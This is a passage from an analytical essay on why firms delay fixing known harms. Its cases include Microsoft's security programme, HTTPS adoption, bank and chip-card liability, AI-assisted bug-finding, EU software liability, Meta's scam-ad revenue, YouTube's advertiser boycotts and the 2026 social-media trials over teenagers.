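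Another account, in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), gives more credit to people inside the company. The security specialist Michael Howard recalls explaining software flaws to Gates at a two-hour meeting in December 2001 and giving him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had co-written. Gates read it over the weekend and loved it. The two accounts are compatible. The book came out that December, so it must have been under way before Nimda. Some employees had therefore cared about security before there was much commercial reason to. Gates probably agreed to the meeting because of the worms and Gartner's advice.

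### What Microsoft's programme cost and changed

Microsoft planned to have about 7,000 programmers stop normal work in February 2002 for security training, according to a USENIX conference slide, *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites the New York Times. In July, Gates told customers that the pause had lasted nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost more than $100 million. That was about a third of one per cent of Microsoft's revenue for the year.

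The first results were mixed. In January 2003 Gates sent millions of customers and partners an update on the programme, which CRN's *Gates Memo* reprinted. Two days later a worm called Slammer spread through Microsoft's database software to about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. A fix had been available for six months, but Microsoft had not installed it on some of its own computers. Another worm, Blaster, hit home users that August, a month after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that the worm exploited.

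These worms showed that publishing repairs was not enough, so Microsoft changed Windows' default behaviour. Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update released in August 2004, switched on a firewall to block unexpected connections, pushed users towards automatic updates and made memory errors harder to exploit. Microsoft also made a set of security checks compulsory for most new products. By its own count, it issued 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in that system's first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000. Outsiders may have examined one system more closely than the other, but the difference is large.

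In 2019 a Microsoft engineer reported that memory errors still made up about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year. Programming languages that prevent most of these errors had existed for decades, but moving tens of millions of lines of code to a new language would have cost far more than training and review. Microsoft could meet its customers' demand for fewer disasters without eliminating the errors that caused them.

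### Encrypting the web

An ordinary web connection, called HTTP, sends everything in readable form. HTTPS encrypts the traffic and verifies the website's identity. The browser company Netscape introduced it in 1994, mainly to protect payments and passwords. For years afterwards, many sites encrypted only the login page. After login, the site recognised users by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sent with every request. Because those requests were unencrypted, anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy the cookie and take over the account.

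In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that let people without technical skill do this. He wrote on his blog (codebutler, 2010) that the problem had been "talked about to death" while very popular websites still failed to protect their users. Butler and Gallagher (2010) explain in their slides, *Firesheep*, that the tool was written because companies were neglecting the problem.

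iTnews' *Twitter now HTTPS by default* calls Firesheep a turning point and explains that some sites had held back because of the cost and the risk of slower pages. Facebook offered HTTPS as an option three months after Firesheep, and Twitter did so in March 2011, then made it the default in early 2012. But Google had already encrypted Gmail by default in January 2010, in the same week that it disclosed a break-in from China. Its engineers found that the extra work took up less than 1 per cent of their servers' processing power. Large sites could therefore have afforded encryption by 2010 at the latest, and what Facebook and Twitter had lacked was a reason to hurry.

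For a small site, the main obstacle was the certificate, a digital document in which a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, confirms that the site's owner controls its address. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) found in *Let's Encrypt* that the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year in 2015. One company gave certificates away for non-commercial use but charged to cancel them. Installing a certificate often took an administrator more than an hour, and about a fifth of certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

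Aas and his co-authors, from the browser maker Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the University of Michigan and elsewhere, set up a nonprofit to solve this. Their service, Let's Encrypt, opened to the public on 3 December 2015. It issues free certificates, and software on the website's server requests, installs and renews them. It had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019 and had 13 full-time staff that May. The average price of a commercial certificate had risen slightly by mid-2019, to about $185.

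Google was meanwhile putting pressure on sites to adopt encryption. Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014) announced that its search engine would slightly favour HTTPS sites, affecting fewer than 1 per cent of searches. Its browser, Chrome, applied stronger pressure in three stages, listed in VentureBeat's *Chrome will start marking all HTTP sites as not secure in July* (2018). In January 2017 Chrome began showing the words "Not secure" on HTTP pages that collected passwords or card numbers. It extended the warning to any HTTP page where the user typed something in October 2017, and to all HTTP pages in July 2018.

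### Did cheaper certificates or browser warnings do more?

The share of page loads that used HTTPS rose quickly over these years:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Page loads in Firefox | 38% (October 2015) | 53% (February 2017) |
| Page loads in Chrome | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (about 2020) |
| Top 100 sites using HTTPS by default | 37 (2016) | 83 (2018) |

The first row comes from BetaNews' *HTTPS now protects half of all web traffic* (2017), the second from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), and the third from Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*.

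Free certificates can explain little of the change on the biggest sites. A company with one of the hundred most visited sites could always afford $178, and Aas and colleagues report that none of the top 100 used Let's Encrypt until mid-2019. In September 2019, Let's Encrypt certificates protected only 3.7 per cent of the secure connections made by a sample of Firefox users. Even if all of those connections had previously been unencrypted, they would account for only a small part of a rise of more than 40 percentage points. The warnings can't explain the whole rise either, since most of the increase in Firefox came before Chrome displayed the first one. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013 had given large companies another reason to encrypt.

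The evidence suggests that cost and effort affected whether small sites adopted HTTPS. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reports a scan of the million most popular sites in August 2017. Of the top 10,000, 60 per cent supported HTTPS, compared with 45 per cent of the rest. Among sites with a valid secure connection, 17 per cent of the smaller ones used a certificate from Let's Encrypt, which issues them free and automatically, compared with only 4 per cent of the top ones. When smaller sites changed certificate authority, they moved to Let's Encrypt 29 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for top sites.

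HTTPS use also varied widely with the company that hosted the site. Cloudflare switched HTTPS on automatically and for free, and 81 per cent of the smaller sites using it had a valid secure connection. At GoDaddy, which charged for HTTPS on most plans, the figure was 24 per cent, about the same as for sites that ran their own servers. Mirian and colleagues measured correlations, and the two companies' customers may have differed in other ways. But few owners of small sites would have chosen a host for its encryption, so the default setting probably explains much of the gap.

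The best evidence that a low price wasn't enough comes from after 2020, when certificates had been free for years but, Thompson and colleagues report, HTTPS use had largely stopped rising. Some of the remaining HTTP pages were hard to convert, such as the settings pages of home routers, which can't easily get a certificate. But when Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits, it found that for many of them the change wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Many of these companies used HTTP only to redirect visitors to a secure page, so users never saw a warning.

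On 21 October 2026 Google announced that, by default, Chrome now asks every user for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the old label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data, but that a browser could do no more than show a label while much of the web was still unencrypted. The falling cost of encryption therefore let browsers put more pressure on site owners. Google could hardly have put a full-page warning in front of half the web in 2015, when avoiding it would have cost the average site owner $178 a year. It could be strict with the remaining sites once encryption was free and nearly all the others had adopted it.

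### Who paid when a cash machine was wrong

Banks have more reason than most software companies to care about security, because thieves are after their money. Even so, how well they protected their cash machines depended on who bore the loss. In the United States, a bank's experts said a customer must have made a withdrawal that she denied making, and the court believed her. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible.

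British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were mistaken, lying or the victims of their own relatives. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* describes how this kept the banks ignorant of their own weaknesses. Because disputed withdrawals tended to happen near the customer's home, the banks blamed careless customers. But a local bank employee who stole cards would produce the same pattern. The banks might have been able to tell the two apart from central records of complaints, but nobody kept any. In June 1992 a minister said that errors affected at most two cash-machine transactions in three million. After hundreds of customers sued, the official figure rose in steps to one in 34,000, which was 44 times the minister's figure. Anderson guessed that the true figure was one in 10,000.

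American banks suffered much less fraud, and according to Anderson they spent less on security than European banks but spent it better. Some customers exploited the American rule by lying, which cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. Anderson was a paid expert for the British customers, and he gives no side-by-side fraud totals for the two countries. His comparison is still useful because banks in both places used much the same technology, so equipment is unlikely to explain the difference.

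### Why American cards got chips so late

American banks were slower than European ones to replace the magnetic stripe on payment cards. The stripe holds fixed data, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for every purchase, so a copied code is useless the next time. French banks had put chips on all their cards by the end of 1992, and Britain switched in the mid-2000s.

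America was late to switch to chip cards partly because phone calls there were cheap, so shops could check each card with the bank at the time of sale, which caught many stolen cards. European shops often couldn't do this, so they needed cards that terminals could verify without contacting the bank. The other reason was that American shops would have to buy the new terminals, while the banks that issued the cards usually paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. The consultancy Javelin estimated that the whole switch would cost more than $8 billion, most of it for terminals. As other countries adopted chips, counterfeiters increasingly used their copies in America. By 2012 the United States had about a quarter of the world's card spending and almost half of the fraud.

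In 2011 Visa announced a liability shift for 1 October 2015, and the other card networks adopted similar rules. Before that date, if a thief copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy to buy a $1,000 television, the bank that issued the card lost the $1,000. Afterwards, if the shop's terminal couldn't read chips, the loss fell on the shop's bank, which normally passed it on to the shop. The issuing bank still paid if it had never put a chip on the card. It also paid if both it and the shop had switched to chips, but then a counterfeit would rarely work. A shop that sold a lot of televisions now had good reason to spend a few hundred dollars on a terminal, though a café might reasonably decide to wait.

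The networks did this by contract, without a court ruling or a new law. They gave shops four years' notice, and the theft of some 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013 made the switch to chips more urgent. Petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to convert, had until 2021. By 2019 about 80 per cent of American shops took chip cards, according to Visa, and counterfeit fraud at shops that had switched had fallen by around three-quarters since just before the deadline.

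Fraud moved to payments that chips did not protect. The Federal Reserve found that losses from fraudulent card payments made in person fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while losses from remote payments, mostly online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so the total went up. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chips did not cause all of the rise in remote fraud, but British losses from online, phone and mail-order fraud had also more than doubled in the four years after 2004. Judging the new OxyContin pill by OxyContin abuse alone has a similar problem, because it misses people who switched to heroin. Murdoch and Anderson, in *Security Protocols and Evidence*, say that Britain's chip cards were meant only to keep fraud under control, and that banks weigh the losses against the price of the system, the nuisance to customers and the embarrassment of admitting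 that they need better security.

The dates for the three cases are as follows:

| | Memory errors in Windows | Unencrypted web | American card stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented harm | 1988, on Unix machines | no firm date, public demonstrations by 2007 | by the 1980s |
| First knowledge inside the companies | by 1999 | 1994, as a threat | at once, by issuing banks |
| First feasible fix | 1998, protective compilers | by 2010 for large sites, December 2015 for small ones | 1992, French chip cards |
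| First commercial pressure | September 2001 | October 2010 for social networks, January 2017 for most sites | October 2015, announced in 2011 |
| Fix in general use | from August 2004, in part | 2017–2020 | about 2019 |

The gap for memory errors was at least 16 years, but only about three of those were incentive lag at Microsoft, between its 1999 repair and the 2002 memo. The incentive lag for American cards was close to twenty years if it began with the French chips, or a few years less if it began in the mid-1990s, when the international standard made foreign cards compatible. Web encryption had a long incentive lag at some large companies but almost none at many small sites, which could not realistically use HTTPS until someone made it free and automatic.

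### Cheaper bug-finding

Artificial intelligence has since reduced the cost of finding flaws. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that search software for flaws and repair them. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

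Attackers can use the same tools, and a calculation by Anderson helps to show who gains. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. Defenders with 10 million hours find about 10,000, or 1 per cent, so they have almost certainly missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10 per cent, which would take ten times as many hours.) If better tools speed up both sides equally, one year of testing looks like this:

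| Speed of testing | Bugs the defenders find | Attacker's bugs that the defenders missed |
|---|---|---|
| as in 2001 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times faster | 63% | 37 |
| 300 times faster | 95% | 15 |
| 1,000 times faster | 99.995% | fewer than 1 |

Equal progress helps the attacker at first, because many bugs are still undiscovered, and helps the defenders later, when few are left. The calculation assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, that new code adds none and that every user installs every fix immediately. Slammer spread through a hole six months after a fix was released, so the dangerous middle period could last much longer than the table suggests.

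PHP, a free programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, went through something like this middle period. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had found with help from OpenAI and Google AI models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their own sites because they feared that attackers using AI would act before site owners had installed the fixes. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks.

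PHP has no paying customers or licence revenue to lose, so the pressures that worked on Microsoft hardly apply. Cheap tools let outsiders find its flaws before its developers have a reason to look. Somebody still has to check each report, write a repair that doesn't break existing websites and persuade site owners to install it, which takes far longer for some flaws than for others.

### European liability for software

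The European Union has begun to shift the cost of insecure software onto the companies that make it. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold there. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, the Act's main duties will require them to design products securely and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

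A fine of 2.5 per cent of Microsoft's revenue in 2002 would have been about $700 million, seven times what Gates said the security review had cost. If the review had been certain to prevent such a fine, it would have paid for itself if the chance of the fine was above one in seven, even if no customer had cared about security. Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, so the break-even probability would have been higher.

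The EU also revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to treat software as a product. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving that the maker was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect, and a licence can't exclude the claim. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which would have helped the neighbours of DuPont's plant. The new rules cover only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so as of early December 2026 they do not yet apply to anything on sale. They also do not cover losses suffered by businesses, which bore much of the cost of Code Red and Slammer.

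The directive exempts free software that volunteers supply outside any business, as PHP's developers largely do. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for flaws in that code, even though it did not write it. That gives the company a reason to help pay for the upkeep of software it has been using for free.

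## When do internet platforms act against harms they know about?

Platforms such as Facebook sometimes earn money from the people doing the harm, because scammers buy ads, whereas software makers rarely earn anything from the intruders who exploit their products. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube charge most users nothing and make nearly all their money from advertisers. Users affect that income only if enough of them leave or look at fewer ads, while a large advertiser can move its spending elsewhere in a day.

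### Scam advertisements on Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has known about scam ads on its platforms since 2018 at the latest. These ads promote fake investments, useless cures and goods that never arrive. In April 2018 Martin Lewis, a British consumer journalist, sued Facebook over scam ads that used his face. He dropped the case in January 2019, after the company agreed to give £3 million to a charity and add a button for reporting such ads in Britain.

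The scale of scam advertising on Meta's platforms became public in November 2025, when Reuters began a series that published figures from the company's internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the series. In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that users saw 15 billion scam ads with clear signs of fraud every day, and that these ads alone earned it about $7 billion a year.

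Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster, and the company banned only those it rated at least 95 per cent certain to be one. If a thousand advertisers each had a 90 per cent chance of being fraudulent, about 900 would be fraudsters, but Meta would have banned none of them. The high threshold would protect the other hundred or so, which are honest businesses. Meta instead charged suspected fraudsters higher prices. The surcharge worked like a tax on pollution, except that Meta kept the money. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, so the surcharge probably did some good.

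Meta gave advertisers that spent more money more chances before blocking them. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. In 2022 managers told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities or major brands, because those scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers.

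Meta also limited how much revenue enforcement could cost it. According to one document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Over six months, Meta earned $3.5 billion from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, so a team that kept to the limit could have removed at most 4 per cent of those ads, measured by revenue.

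### Meta's sum

Meta's staff made much the same comparison as the inequality. They regarded fines for scam ads as certain and expected them to reach up to $1 billion, which is the expected sanction *S* if *p* is one and there is no delay. The fix would cost up to $7 billion a year in lost sales from ads with clear signs of fraud (*C*). At the upper estimates, those ads would earn enough to pay the fines in about 52 days.

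The $7 billion overstates the cost, because other advertisers would buy much of the space that scammers left. But even if they replaced three-quarters of the lost sales, removing the scams would cost Meta $1.75 billion a year. Meta would profit from removing them only if they were driving away enough users and honest advertisers to outweigh that cost, and the documents contain no estimate of how much revenue Meta loses this way.

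Regulators often asked for a particular fix, which was to check the identity of every advertiser. The documents put these figures on it:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Introducing identity checks worldwide | about $2 billion |
| Sales lost by blocking unverified advertisers | up to 4.8% of revenue, or $7.9 billion a year |
| Expected fines for scam ads | up to $1 billion |
| Possible liability for users' losses in Europe and Britain | up to $9.3 billion |

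Checking everyone would have cost up to $9.9 billion in the first year, nearly ten times the expected fines. If Europe and Britain had made Meta liable for its users' losses, the two penalties together could have reached $10.3 billion, enough to justify the first year's cost.

Meta could have started verifying all advertisers in any country within six weeks. It had required identity documents for American political ads since 2018, and Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers. Meta chose to verify every advertiser only where the law required it.

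In 2024 Taiwan's regulators told Meta to verify every advertiser or pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Ads that broke Meta's rules brought in about $342 million a year in Taiwan, and fines on 1,900 ads would have equaled that revenue. Meta's staff calculated that disobeying would cost more than the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied before the deadline.

Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads fell by 96 per cent. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29 per cent. The two figures measure different things, and Taiwan had also begun scanning Meta's ads with its own software. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue because its system showed the blocked ads more often in other countries.

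Regulators in Japan looked for scams by searching Meta's public library of ads, and Meta found a cheaper way to satisfy them. Its staff ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. The documents give the aim as making scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not require identity checks. Stone replied that removing an ad from the library also removes it from the platform. That is true, but the method missed scams that nobody in government was likely to search for.

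Meta was also able to reduce scams without identity checks. It calculated that about 19 per cent of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling and other banned content. A special team cut that to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, after what one document calls "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Stone says that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

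Stone also called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but he gave no corrected figure. He denied that Meta acts only when forced and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. Managers did plan to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads, from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. They planned to start in countries where they expected regulators to act soon.

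After the documents came out, the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025 and California's Santa Clara County did so in May 2026. Horwitz and Paul (2026), in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, report that on 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to sue. It wants Meta to give up its gains from scam ads as well as pay penalties. Unlike a fixed fine of $1 billion, that sanction would grow with the revenue from the ads. Meta calls the suit unfounded and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year and expanded its checks on advertisers. It said verified advertisers accounted for 70 per cent of its revenue by December 2025, up from 55 per cent in 2024.

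### Why the expected fines were so small

Part of the reason is Section 230, a provision of American law from 1996. The year before, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel, partly because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate. Congress responded with a rule that an online service is not the publisher of what other people post on it, and that it may remove objectionable material without losing this protection. Facebook is therefore usually not liable for a fraudulent claim in a user's post, though a newspaper that printed the same claim in a reader's letter could be. Courts have extended the immunity to paid ads.

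Section 230 immunity does not cover material that the company helped to create, or the company's own promises. In 2024 a federal appeals court let two people cheated by Facebook advertisers sue Meta for breach of contract, because Meta's terms of service promised action against scams, but rejected their negligence claim. Rhode Island accuses Meta of helping to create scam ads, which would put them outside Section 230. In another scam-ad case, the Consumer Federation of America disputes that the law gives Meta sweeping immunity, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). The case for immunity is even weaker when a company's own software produces the content, as with chatbots that talk to minors or AI-generated sexual images.

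European law protects a platform until it learns of illegal content, after which it must act. Since 2023 the Digital Services Act has also required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide revenue, which for Meta in 2024 would have been $9.9 billion. But the first fine under the Act, against the social network X in December 2025, was only €120 million. In November 2025, European negotiators agreed that a platform that leaves up a fraud after a warning will have to repay banks that compensated the victims, a liability shift similar to the American rule on chip cards.

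### YouTube and its advertisers

YouTube, which Google owns, had known for years that extremists used it to recruit. In 2008 the American senator Joe Lieberman asked it to take down videos by al-Qaeda and similar groups. YouTube removed some but left up those that did not break its rules. In 2010 a student who had watched sermons by the extremist preacher Anwar al-Awlaki online stabbed a British member of parliament. YouTube removed many of the sermons, but others remained.

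In February 2017 The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on extremist videos, and that some of the brands' money went to the people who posted them. More stories followed in March. On 17 March the British government and several large advertisers suspended their YouTube ads. Four days later Google promised stricter rules and more control over where ads appeared. Large American companies such as AT&T withdrew anyway. On 6 April YouTube stopped running ads on any channel with fewer than 10,000 total views. It made this change nine years after Lieberman's request, but only three weeks after the British government suspended its ads.

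These changes helped advertisers more than viewers. YouTube could satisfy a carmaker by taking its ad off an extremist video, even if the video stayed up. It began removing far more extremist videos only after terrorist attacks in Britain that spring and pressure from European governments. In November 2017 The New York Times found 18,600 videos in a search for Awlaki's name, down from more than 70,000.

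Advertisers got equally fast results with a problem that endangered children. Men were leaving sexual comments on innocent videos of young girls and marking the moments they found arousing. In November 2017, volunteers who reported such comments for YouTube told the BBC that part of the reporting system had not worked for over a year. Several brands withdrew their ads, and YouTube disabled comments on more than 625,000 videos. But the comments continued on other videos. On 17 February 2019, YouTube user Matt Watson published a video showing how easy they were to find. Disney, Nestlé and AT&T suspended their ads within days. On 28 February, YouTube said it would turn off comments on nearly all videos featuring children, using a setting that had existed for years.

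YouTube was slower to change its recommendations, which led viewers from one video of a scantily dressed child to the next. When researchers pointed this out later in 2019, the company declined to stop recommending videos of children altogether. It said that recommendations were the largest source of traffic and that removing them would hurt people who made videos for a living. It restricted recommendations only for videos it judged to put children at risk.

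YouTube passed much of the cost of reassuring advertisers on to its creators, who make the videos and receive a share of the ad revenue. Its software removed ads from many harmless videos about war, sex education or gay life, and some creators lost most of their income. In January 2018 YouTube began requiring channels to have 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year to earn ad revenue. YouTube said that 99 per cent of the channels that lost their ads had earned less than $100 in the previous year, but a creator who had spent three years building a small channel could still suddenly lose all its ad income. Creators could not put as much pressure on YouTube as advertisers could, because few of them had another platform to move to.

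Not every change followed a boycott. In January 2019, before Watson's video, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer conspiracy videos, as critics in the press and inside the company had long demanded.

### The Facebook boycott of 2020

Facebook's advertisers had much less effect. In June 2020 American civil rights groups asked companies to stop buying ads on Facebook for July, in protest at hate speech and misinformation. More than a thousand joined. On 26 June, when the consumer goods company Unilever announced a pause, Facebook's shares fell 8 per cent. Zuckerberg announced some new rules that day, including a wider ban on hateful ads. But he told employees that Facebook would not change its policies because of a threat "to any percent of our revenue", and predicted that the advertisers would soon be back.

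He was right about the revenue. Facebook had about nine million advertisers, and the hundred largest supplied only 16 per cent of its revenue. In the first three weeks of July, its ad sales were about 10 per cent higher than a year before, the same growth as in the previous quarter. Total revenue for the full July to September quarter was 22 per cent higher than a year before.

The YouTube boycott of 2017 did not visibly hurt Google's parent company either, since its revenue rose by 23 per cent that year. Lost sales therefore don't explain why one boycott worked better than the other. YouTube wanted the money that big brands were spending on television, so it needed those brands as customers. They also asked YouTube to keep their ads away from offensive videos, which it could do cheaply. Facebook's critics wanted it to change what millions of users could post, and they had announced in advance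 that the boycott would last a month.

### Teenagers on Instagram

The teenagers at risk were users whose attention Meta sold to advertisers. From 2019, Instagram's researchers surveyed and interviewed teenagers about the app's effects. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The Wall Street Journal published the research in September 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied.

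Facebook answered that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that some of the research involved only a few dozen teenagers. For eleven of twelve problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said that Instagram helped than said it hurt. The exception was body image. Both sides relied on what teenagers believed about the app, which is weak evidence of what it did to them.

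Within two weeks Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In May of that year, 44 attorneys general had asked the company to abandon the plan, but their request alone had not been enough (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children*, 2026).

Another danger was contact with adult strangers. School districts that later sued Meta alleged, citing its internal documents, that researchers had recommended in 2019 making every teenager's account private by default, which would hide their posts from strangers. The company's growth team reportedly estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. According to a separate lawsuit, an internal email had put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user at about $270. Together these figures suggest a loss of roughly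 $400 million in lifetime value for each year's lost users. That was a large loss to accept in 2020, when no jury had held a social network liable for its design.

Instagram made new accounts private for users under 16 in 2021. In September 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which made all teenagers' accounts private by default, limited who could message them and muted notifications at night. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings. By then dozens of states had sued the company, and the US Senate had passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3. A House committee was due to consider the bill the day after Instagram's announcement.

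The new protections may have been weaker than they sounded. In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and several academic and campaign groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. They judged that eight worked well and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta called the report misleading.

### How much harm does social media do?

Scientists disagree about whether social media has made young people in general more depressed. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt point out that depression among American teenagers, especially girls, began to rise in the early 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. But many other things changed in those years, and the rise was smaller or absent in some countries where teenagers also had phones.

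Large surveys find only a weak link between adolescents' use of digital technology and their well-being. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. A small average association could hide serious harm to a few, and it could also arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

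Studies that come closer to an experiment have found some harm, mostly among adults. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened after it arrived, by about a fifth as much as when a person loses a job. In another study, people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 became slightly happier. Neither study tested teenagers on Instagram. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. That year the US surgeon general warned that nobody could yet call social media safe enough for adolescents.

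Court filings published in November 2025 describe a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says the method was flawed because participants may have reported what they expected to feel. That objection is reasonable, since participants knew they had stopped using Facebook, but Meta had the data and the means to try a better design if it wanted the answer.

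The evidence for some harms does not depend on this dispute. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, killed herself in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on Instagram and other sites. In 2022 a coroner found that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". In a 2021 survey by Instagram, 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. The gap for harms like these began by 2017, though it may not have begun at all for a general rise in depression.

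### The trials of 2026

The plaintiffs attacked the design of the apps because of Section 230. They argued that endless scrolling and notifications are the companies' own work, not content posted by users. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury accepted this argument in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report that the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent after more than 40 hours of deliberation. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

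Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platform itself (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The distinction is hard to draw, since few people would keep scrolling if the feed had no content. The judge refused, and Meta appealed in July. If a higher court accepts the argument, most of the design cases will become much weaker.

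The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators. In August the judge added $567 million and told the company to change its apps. According to TechRadar's *New Mexico judge calls Meta a 'public nuisance'*, he compared Meta to a factory emitting "noxious pollution", the textbook example of an externality.

Other defendants paid to avoid a trial. Breathitt County, a small school district in Kentucky, said it had borne the cost of students' mental health problems. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* reports that Meta paid $9 million and that Snap, TikTok and YouTube paid the rest. The $27 million total exceeded the district's annual budget. About 1,200 similar cases were pending, according to Fortune (2026). If Meta settled them for $9 million each, it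 would pay nearly $11 billion.

The largest case, which a group of states had filed in 2023, went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. Eight days later, and one day after the head of Instagram testified, Meta settled with 47 states for between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion. It admitted no wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

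- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift
- no notifications during school hours or at night
- no visible counts of likes
- an optional feed that does not use an algorithm to keep them scrolling
- an independent auditor to check that Meta complies

Some of these may not help. Instagram had tested hiding like counts years earlier and found no change in users' overall well-being, according to the documents that Haugen released.

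Meta will pay over ten years, so even the maximum is about $1.7 billion a year, or 1 per cent of its 2024 revenue. Harvard researchers estimated that Instagram earned $4 billion in 2022 from Americans aged 13 to 17. Meta could have treated the payments alone as a cost of doing business, so the states' power to enforce the new limits matters more.

The amount Meta pays depends on its competitors. If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, Meta pays the higher amount, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. Meta's position resembles DuPont's on CFCs, because a company that limits teenagers' time on its own app risks losing them to a rival. Meta has urged its competitors to adopt the same measures.

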